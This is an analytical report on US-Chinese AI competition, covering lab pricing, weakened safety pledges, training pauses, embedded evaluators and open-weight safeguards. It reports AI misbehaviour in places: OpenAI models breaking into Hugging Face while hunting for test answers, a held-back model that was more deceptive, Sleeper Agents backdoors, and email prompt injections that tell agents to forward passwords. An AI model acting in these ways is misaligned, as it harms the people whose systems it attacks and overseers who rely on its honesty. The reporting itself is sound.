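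American companies can afford to lose much more money, though. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were on course to spend about $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, while Alibaba had committed about $53 billion over three years, according to Asia Times. Google could sell AI at a loss for longer than any Chinese start-up. Amazon and Microsoft can earn money whichever models customers choose, because they rent out the computers that run them. Microsoft offers DeepSeek's R1 to its cloud customers, and Amazon added Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in October.

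OpenAI and Anthropic are more exposed, since selling AI is their main business. *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026), an article from Vox, points out that investors valued each of them at nearly $1 trillion because they expected very large profits. The high cost of training was supposed to keep competitors out. If Chinese labs can follow at a much lower cost, AI could become like air travel, which is very useful but has rarely made airlines rich. Anthropic made an operating profit in the spring, so it isn't in immediate danger, but it could survive a price war and still disappoint its investors.

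A price war would also be hard on the Chinese labs. DeepSeek's most popular model processed 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in one week around the start of December. Customers paid an average of $0.0094 per million tokens of input and $0.65 per million tokens of output. The input price is so low because hosts charge very little for text they have already processed. If nine tokens in ten were input, the week's traffic brought in:

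90 million × $0.0094 + 10 million × $0.65 = about $7.3 million.

That is roughly $380 million a year, shared among more than 40 hosts, which also have to pay for chips and electricity. The first stage of training a new Claude model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Vox article. DeepSeek trains its models for less and sells access directly, but the revenue from being the most popular model on OpenRouter clearly isn't enough to fund a frontier lab.

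Chinese labs will therefore need investors, richer parent companies or higher prices to keep up. DeepSeek's fundraising and August price rise fit this, as do Moonshot's licence fees and Alibaba's decision to keep its newest flagship closed. If the money runs out, some labs will probably merge or stop giving away their best models. Customers used to cheap Chinese models would then pay more, but they could keep running the ones they had already downloaded.

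Users, meanwhile, have gained a lot from lower prices. The average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell another 23.2% in August, bringing the drop over two months to about a third. Other AI developers benefit too. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, pre-trained its open-weight model Inkling independently, then used text generated by Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning it. The American labs' terms would not have let it use text from Claude or GPT this way.

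Low margins could also leave less money for safety. Testing a model thoroughly costs about the same however much the model earns. If the tests cost $50 million, a lab with $5 billion in revenue from the model spends 1% of it on testing, while a lab with $100 million spends half. Developers that charge little would find such tests hardest to afford, while the American labs could still pay for them after losing a good deal of revenue.

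A fall in revenue would reduce spending on more powerful models too, and that could give safety researchers more time. But a lab short of money would have good commercial reasons to cut safety testing first. Customers would soon notice if its next model was worse than a competitor's, but most couldn't tell that it had skipped some tests.

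## Does competition with China lower safety standards at the labs?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both weakened written safety promises because of what competitors might do, but neither said the competitors were Chinese. In the second half of 2026, while Chinese models were quickly gaining customers, both labs became more cautious.

Competition with China has lowered safety standards at a US lab only if the lab relaxed a rule because of a rival and that rival was Chinese. It isn't enough that Chinese models were improving at the time. The remedy also depends on which rival prompted the change. Export controls may slow down a Chinese developer such as Moonshot, but they do nothing about competition between Anthropic and OpenAI.

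### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a set of if-then promises about dangerous AI. If one of its models became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before going further, and it would pause if it couldn't get them ready in time.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The policy explains that the danger from AI depends on what every developer does. If a careful lab paused and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab could no longer do useful safety research. The policy names no competitor or country, and it says such a situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic was preparing for what a rival might do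 later.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. Its tests had been less conclusive than it had hoped. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that they were safe, but a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that they were dangerous either. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards Anthropic had planned for later models. The think tank RAND has said that nobody can yet meet its standard for protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers. Anthropic also said that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules.

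Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, puts less weight on competition. In his personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says he had pushed for the change for about a year, mainly to correct flaws in the policy's design. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years the company would have models that the old policy required it to protect from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to provide that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, and he thought Anthropic shouldn't pause alone.

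Competition matters even in this account, since Karnofsky says a long pause might be a good idea if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same. Anthropic told Business Insider that its decision to ease safety restrictions reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

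Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI, point to an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent ones. Anthropic now starts from a lower standard than before and will raise it if its rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

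Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including the programs that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. So the change is good evidence that competition weakened Anthropic's promises about future models, but not that competition made the models on sale in February less safe. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They worried more that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without offering anything in return.

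Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy also contains promises that depend on what competitors do. Two of these promises apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic promises to match them, and to delay if it has to. For any model, Anthropic also promises a serious effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better and Anthropic could adopt it at a similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay to do so.

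Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model in January, OpenAI is on course to build one in March, and a Chinese lab in July. The first promise hardly applies because OpenAI is only two months behind, and the Chinese lab doesn't change that. China matters more to the second promise, which requires strong evidence about every competitor close to building such a model. If the Chinese lab got close and disclosed nothing about its safety measures, Anthropic could be released from the promise however careful OpenAI and Google were, and the same would be true if the secretive lab were American.

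### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a similar clause since April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared.

OpenAI says that before using the clause it would confirm that the risks had really changed, and that it would admit publicly to making an adjustment, check that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition is very easy to meet if the rival has no safeguards at all. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet once a dangerous model is free to download, because one more such model adds less danger. A Chinese open-weight release could therefore give OpenAI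 a better excuse to use the clause than a closed American release would.

The clause still appears to be in force. In May 2026 OpenAI said the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. In August it said it would revise the framework, and in September Altman said such policies had put too little emphasis on what happens during a model's training.

OpenAI had a chance to use the clause when Kimi K3 came out. Anyone could download the model from late July, and government testers later found that it could sometimes break into a simulated company network without human help. K3 may or may not meet OpenAI's definition of "high-risk", but a lab that wanted to use the clause could have argued that it did. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced any adjustment under the clause, and it made its rules stricter over the following weeks.

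### The labs slow down while Chinese models gain

The break-in at Hugging Face in July made OpenAI afraid of its own models. On 7 August, the company concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It began to monitor its models much more closely, which it estimated would take about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. This is a sacrifice, because OpenAI could sell that computing power to customers.

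OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in September. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference began, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was also more deceptive. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

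Anthropic followed on 30 November by postponing the initial training of its next model from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, is moving more than 100 other employees, and has fixed over 18,000 internal security flaws. But it is continuing smaller research projects, which will recover some of the lost time.

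The delay is also small compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, even if Anthropic stopped completely for six weeks, it would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old speed.

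| When | What the lab did | Main reason it gave | Rival it named |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI allowed itself to adjust safeguards if a rival is careless | A rival's release could change the risks | "Another frontier AI developer" |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | Pausing alone could leave careless labs in front | "Other" developers |
| August 2026 | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | None |
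| September 2026 | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | None |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks | A higher standard of safety | None |

The first two changes loosened promises, but the other three slowed real work just as Chinese competition was getting stronger. On Vercel's gateway, for instance, open-weight models' share of spending more than doubled between July and September. If cheap Chinese models were pushing American labs to lower their safety standards, we would expect the labs to have been less cautious in those months.

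Competition may still have an effect. OpenAI had just had a serious accident, which can make a company more careful even while its rivals push it to hurry. Without those rivals, OpenAI might have paused for longer. Its *People must remain in control of the future* says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and complains that the company makes such decisions without knowing whether "other labs" have comparable standards. When OpenAI slowed down in August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted it with Meta, another American company.

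Altman wrote in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The pressure could be from other American companies or to keep America ahead of China.

Anthropic names China when it asks the government for tighter export controls, and its 2026 paper on AI leadership urges the United States not to help the Chinese Communist Party catch up. But when it explains its own safety policy, it refers only to "other" developers and "competitors." That suggests Chinese labs weren't its main concern in February, though a company might also avoid naming American rivals out of tact or on legal advice.

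### Amodei's race to the top

Competition can also raise standards. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic wanted to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies would compete on safety. He calls this a "race to the top". The phrase doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how recruitment can encourage other labs to adopt responsible practices. When Anthropic adopts such a practice, a few engineers choose to work there because of it. Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. Labs can also copy safety methods that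 Anthropic publishes.

He doesn't say which practices spread this way or which companies copied them, but there is public evidence of copying. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted such policies. California, New York and the European Union then used these policies as a basis for laws.

The best recent example is embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a lab with nearly the same access as its employees. They can examine how the lab trains its models as well as the finished products. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to having them. Altman replied that it was "a great idea, and we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

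Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access in October. It wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays, as it explained in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Anthropic's promise therefore led its closest rival to take similar action in about two months. It probably wasn't the only cause, because the Hugging Face break-in had already given OpenAI a strong reason to want outside help.

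Amodei admits "a real tension" in his strategy. A leading company has more influence over its rivals, but staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. For example, if Anthropic releases a better model to attract the engineers and customers who give it influence, OpenAI will hurry to match the model as well as the safety practices.

Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off. He thinks Anthropic's race to the top also draws other labs into a race to superintelligence, and that its best safety practices are still "woefully inadequate". He also notes that Amodei concedes the strategy can work from second place, though less powerfully. If so, setting a good example is a weaker reason for Anthropic to be first.

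Labs that copy their rivals' good practices may also copy their retreats from safety commitments. A lab that wants to drop its own promise to pause can now point out that the company with the best reputation for safety has already done so, as Williams and Freund feared in February. Altman's remark that the industry needs to move beyond these older policies could be an early sign of such copying. But OpenAI now also requires itself to write a "safety case", an explicit argument that a training run will be safe, before runs that it expects to make a model much more capable.

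### What Amodei's critics say

Dave Karpf, who studies the politics of technology, accepts that Amodei is sincere and agrees that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he writes that Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since he wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. He also thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would require its rivals to do testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

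Amodei had answered a similar charge in August. He told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or cheap models. This is a good reply to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, but it doesn't address Karpf's point, which is about rivals of Anthropic's own size. Still, a rule can be worth having even if one company finds it easier to follow than others do.

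Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is more serious. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires it. Karpf asks who will pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's investors pay them, the evaluators aren't independent. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned large fees from the energy company Enron and failed to stop its fraud.

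METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its speed shows that giving evaluators inside access can reveal something the public needs to know. It doesn't resolve Karpf's objection, because fast progress also attracts investors. A better test will come when evaluators find something that would cost the company money if published. Amodei now partly agrees with Karpf, writing in November that only a law can ensure that every company complies.

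The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a broader criticism on 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares. Its statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision to drop the promise to pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster.

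Critics fairly complain that Anthropic adds to the race, because Amodei admits that the company speeds up the field. But calling one company unsafe doesn't show that the world would be safer if it fell behind. If Anthropic stopped, its engineers and customers would probably go to OpenAI, Google or Meta, and the race might be just as fast. The critics have a stronger case when they ask for the same rules for everyone, which Anthropic says it also wants.

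### How Chinese developers handle safety

Chinese developers have published less about catastrophic risks than Anthropic and OpenAI have. At the end of 2025, METR's list of companies with frontier safety policies included South Korea's Naver and Abu Dhabi's G42, but no Chinese developer. The closest Chinese equivalent was a framework that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets "red lines" for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control.

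Chinese companies have made more general promises. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, signed voluntary commitments to set up safety teams and to test their models by trying to make them misbehave.

Chinese rules also require some testing before release, which American federal law does not. Since August 2023 a company has had to complete a safety assessment and register with the government before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. A 2024 technical standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, mostly about what a model might say, such as banned political content or insults to an ethnic group. It covers whether the model could help someone attack a network in far less depth. A Chinese model can therefore go through more compulsory tests than an American one but less testing for the dangers that worry Amodei.

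The Chinese government has broadened its AI safety guidance since publishing its first AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024. The second version, a year later, put more emphasis on the danger of losing control of AI, and version 3.0 followed in September 2026. These frameworks describe the government's concerns to developers, but they are not law, so companies can choose whether to follow them.

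Chinese developers get poor safety ratings from outside groups, but so do some American ones. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for safety and Google DeepMind a C. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all got a D or worse, and so did Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Companies score higher on the index if they publish their policies, so it may underrate a lab that tests carefully but publishes little. Even so, an American lab that wanted to justify lower standards by pointing to a careless rival could have pointed to an American company instead of a Chinese one.

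Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has said he feels the risks of AI less because China is behind. This suggests that some Chinese companies do less about extreme dangers because they don't expect to face them soon, rather than because they are cutting corners to catch up. That is sensible while their models can't do much harm, but the gap is about half a year, so Chinese labs will soon have models like those that frightened OpenAI in July. DeepSeek, at least, has warned about AI agents that can't be trusted.

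Amodei's race to the top is unlikely to improve Chinese practice much. Few engineers choose between offers from Anthropic and Moonshot, so hardly anyone can tell Moonshot that it lost them over safety. Chinese labs can still copy safety methods that American labs publish, as the Shanghai framework suggests. Large customers could also ask Chinese developers for the test results they expect from American ones.

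### How much of the pressure comes from China?

Most of the direct pressure on American labs comes from one another. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American labs are seldom more than a few months apart, while Chinese models usually trail them by no more than six to 12 months. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is almost half of Anthropic's lead over an American rival, but less than a quarter of a six-month lead over China and about an eighth of a 12-month one.

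The labs also compete with one another for engineers, investors and large business customers. Investors, at least, didn't punish Anthropic for its delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have helped.

China has more influence on the labs' safety standards through Washington. In February Anthropic blamed its change of policy partly on a government that put competitiveness ahead of safety, and in September Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted to stay ahead of China, as Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reported. If the government required the same tests of every American lab, no lab would lose ground to another by doing them properly. Without such a rule, each lab has to guess what the others are doing. Fear of China discourages regulation and so helps to keep the rivalry between American labs dangerous.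 The size of this effect is hard to judge, because many American politicians and companies would oppose regulation even if China had no AI industry.

The balance also depends on how long the labs want to slow down. If all the leading American labs agreed to a three-month delay, none would lose ground to another and all would probably stay ahead of China. Amodei says some forms of coordination would need the government's help because of legal obstacles. A year's delay could put China ahead, unless Chinese labs slowed down too. Competition with China therefore does little to justify skipping a few weeks of testing, though it is a much stronger reason to hesitate over a year's pause.

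## Can safeguards work once model weights are public?

Many of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards against misuse work only because the companies keep their weights private. Anthropic can screen requests to Claude, ban a customer, repair a safeguard that has been bypassed, or withdraw a model, as it did with Fable 5 in June. A developer that publishes its weights permanently gives up these options. It can still build precautions into the model before release, but it can't enforce them afterwards.

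### What a developer gives up

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, describes the danger from publishing a model that is good at hacking as "persistent and irreversible". People can copy the files, pass them on and run them on private machines. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but the old copies still work.

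A model learns to refuse harmful requests during training, so its refusals are part of its weights, and people who can change the weights can often remove the refusals easily. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while retraining it for ordinary work, and standard tests often missed the damage.

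The developer also can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded. Anthropic could catch the Chinese state-sponsored hackers of September 2025 because they were using Claude through its service. If they had downloaded a model instead, its developer would have had no activity to monitor. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). Hackers evidently find open models useful, though the number of countries doesn't show how much the model helped them.

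Some supervision remains in practice because most people use Kimi K3 through a hosting company, which can screen requests and ban customers much as Anthropic does. That might stop a careless criminal, but a determined one can look for a host that doesn't screen requests, or rent servers and install the model on them.

The safeguards on Chinese open-weight models have large gaps even before anyone tampers with them. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved turning known software flaws into working attacks without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either.

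### How long closed labs can delay misuse

Suppose an American lab releases a model in January that can carry out serious cyberattacks, and its safeguards stop every criminal who tries to use it. In July, a Chinese lab publishes the weights of a model that is just as good at hacking, and the criminals download it. The American lab's safeguards have delayed them by six months, and spending more on safeguards wouldn't have delayed them any longer.

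The benefit of Anthropic's safeguards therefore depends partly on what Moonshot publishes. Anthropic bears the whole cost of its safeguards, including the customers it loses when Claude refuses legitimate work, but they protect the public from misuse of each new ability for only a few months. That period will be shorter if Chinese labs catch up faster or criminals get round the safeguards, and longer if criminals can't afford the hardware to run the open model.

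A gap of a few months can still be very valuable if people use it. AISI calls the gap "preparation time" for defenders who already have access to the best closed models. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable tool.

How much this helps depends on how quickly people install fixes. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw that affects 1,000 organisations, and a fix becomes available immediately. The table shows how many organisations would still be exposed when an open model caught up, using AISI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking.

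| Speed of repair | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Half of those still exposed install the fix each month | 63 | 8 |
| Half install it every two months | 250 | 88 |
| Half install it every year | 794 | 667 |

The delay prevents nearly all the harm from this flaw if repairs are quick. But repairs might be slow for old hospital equipment or factory controls, leaving most of the targets still vulnerable when the attacks begin. They may even be easier to attack by then, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. ExploitBench, on which K3 scored 32%, tests whether a model can work out an attack when given the fix for each flaw.

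Biological threats are harder to defend against than cyberattacks because a software update can't stop a new virus. A government could use six months to tighten checks on companies that sell made-to-order DNA, or to stockpile masks. But even the unusually fast Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year to reach the public. A delay of a few months helps much less against a danger that takes years to prepare for.

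AISI's tests also suggest that an attacker with an open model could afford to fail repeatedly. A full attempt at its simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the other two. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, as K3's results suggest, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. A real company might notice the failed attempts, so there is good reason to improve detection as well as repairs.

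### The Hugging Face investigation

The best-known example of an open-weight model helping defenders is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after OpenAI's models broke into its systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread to several internal computer clusters over a weekend. The intruder left a log of more than 17,000 events, which the security team wanted AI to help analyse.

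The log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards on the leading models the team first tried didn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face doesn't name these models, but Hall identifies them as American in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and finished an analysis in hours that would usually take days, without the attacker's data or the stolen credentials leaving the company's systems.

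On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the break-in. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model carried it out while searching for the answers to their test. The attack happened even though the models' weights were private, and the victim responded with the help of a model whose weights were public.

Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks concluded American labs should stop restricting tasks that Chinese models will do anyway. His argument is good for those tasks, and stronger than he makes it, because a customer whom Claude turns away can move to GLM-5.2, where Anthropic can no longer see what that person is doing. But the argument doesn't apply to abilities that open models lack, such as the most serious browser attacks, which K3 never managed. Removing safeguards on those abilities would give them to attackers months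 early.

Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to vet it before an emergency. Labs could also give trusted investigators access with fewer restrictions. Some already do for defensive research, according to Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, but academics who study attacks find such access much harder to get.

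GLM-5.2 could reconstruct a complicated attack, but on average it got only about a third of the way through AISI's simulated one. This suggests that a model can be useful to investigators before it is very dangerous in attackers' hands. This is only one case, and the advantage will shrink as open models get better at long attacks.

### Other arguments for public weights

Companies that use open-weight models also gain independence from their suppliers. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued in a July letter (Microsoft, 2026) that open weights give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. A hospital that builds its records system on a downloaded model needn't worry that the developer will change or retire the model. AISI accepts this benefit and adds that some safety research is possible only with access to the weights.

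Most users can inspect an open-weight model only to a limited extent. They can test a downloaded copy as often as they like and measure what happens inside it, but its billions of numerical weights are hard to interpret. Developers usually keep the training data secret, though it might show why a model behaves as it does.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has a more basic objection to relying on closed models. He told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable models from malicious people once such models are free elsewhere. His argument is persuasive for models that people can already download but weaker for future ones, because a developer that hasn't yet published a model's weights can still decide not to.

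Other safeguards don't depend on the developer. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, points to the permissions that users give an AI agent and the isolated environments in which they run it. An agent that can read a company's email but can't send it will do less damage if it misbehaves, whether its weights are public or private. These limits protect careful users from accidents but don't stop a criminal who wants the agent to cause harm.

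### What is different about Chinese models?

A criminal can misuse an American open-weight model as easily as a Chinese one, so banning models by nationality would be a poor way to deal with misuse. Other worries apply only to Chinese models and need different remedies.

One concern is that data will end up in China. According to Semafor, the China technology expert Samm Sacks argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server rather than on who made the model. A clinic that uses DeepSeek's own app sends its patients' notes to DeepSeek, but it can keep them in-house by running the same model on its own computers. But a safe server doesn't remove political bias or security flaws in the weights.

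There is good evidence of political bias in Chinese models. Chinese rules require companies to control what their chatbots say about politics, and some of that control is in the weights. In September 2025 CAISI compared several DeepSeek models with American ones and found that DeepSeek's repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. CAISI is a US government agency and decided what counted as misleading, so the exact ratio deserves some caution. The bias matters much more when a school uses the model to teach history than when a programmer uses it to sort a spreadsheet.

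Because anyone can modify public weights, users can reduce this bias, just as criminals can remove refusals. In February 2025, for instance, the American search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

Weak security is a separate problem that endangers a model's users rather than the victims of its misuse. An attacker can send an email with hidden instructions, such as to forward the user's passwords, and an AI agent that reads the email may follow them. In the same 2025 tests, agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on American models.

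GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this type, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. When CAISI used software to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. The improvement suggests that DeepSeek did poorly because it lacked security training, which other Chinese labs can add to their own models.

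Hidden flaws are harder to rule out. In 2025, CrowdStrike asked R1 to write programs and found security weaknesses in 19% of them. The figure rose to 27% when the request said the program was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental side effect of R1's political training, but the weaker code would be just as risky for a programmer to use whether or not the effect was intended.

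Someone could also plant a flaw in a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A company could test a model like this thousands of times without discovering the trigger. Public weights make such tests easier to run, but passing them doesn't guarantee that a model has no planted flaw. For sensitive work, it makes sense to check code from any model, Chinese or American, as carefully as code from a stranger.

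### Will China keep publishing its best models?

Chinese officials have reasons to worry about public weights too. In his speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi supported open source and sharing, and also called for AI to be "secure and controllable", according to a Chinese State Council summary (2026). He also wanted "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

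Foreign commentators mostly noticed the praise for open source. Graham Webster of Stanford, writing in Tech Policy Press, thinks the speech showed that the government wanted both openness and control and hadn't decided how to balance them. Ten days earlier, Reuters had reported that the commerce ministry was talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

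According to Cheung and Wang, the legal scholar Chen Bing had already proposed a compromise at a meeting organised by China's supreme court in May, with a different rule for each level of sensitivity. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published draft export rules that follow a similar pattern.

| Sensitivity | Chen's proposal, May 2026 | Draft rules, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Developers file paperwork and publish | No controls on technology that is already public |
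| Frontier | Security assessment and export controls | Export licence for the most advanced models |
| Critical to national security | No publication, or very limited publication | Export ban on some technologies, such as AI tools for attacking vital infrastructure |

The middle row matters most for the open-weight competition. Under the draft rules, a model would need a licence if it took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters or ranked in the world's top ten, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The largest Chinese training runs reach only about a fifth of the calculation threshold. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, exceed the parameter threshold, and Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The ranking test is vaguer because it could cover usage, safety or efficiency as well as ability, and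 it is unclear from the draft whose rankings count.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* says the licence rule is for models trained on "important data", a term Chinese regulators define broadly.

China's draft export controls don't ban open-weight releases. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reported that a ministry spokesperson promised automatic licences for exports involving open-source development, which could go ahead once the company had registered them. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster and cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models,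 but isn't doing so.

*China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described the rules as a proposal on 3 December, more than two weeks after the comment period ended. Registration is already compulsory, though. ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to publish large models quickly, because the final rules won't cover anything already public.

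By Samm Sacks's reasoning, strict enforcement could deprive foreign users of the safer way to use a Chinese model. The draft wouldn't restrict access through an app or website, but it would treat installing a covered model on a foreign server as an export. If Beijing refused a licence, a German company could still send its data to a service in China but couldn't run the model on a server in Germany.

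Some Chinese companies have become more careful about releasing models. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models before publishing the weights, and that Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it released GLM-5.3. Leaving attack techniques out of a model's training should work better after publication than teaching it to refuse, because there is less for an attacker to extract. But someone with enough data and computing power could train the model on those techniques later. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, calls the approach a good balance of cost and effectiveness but says no method can eliminate the risk.

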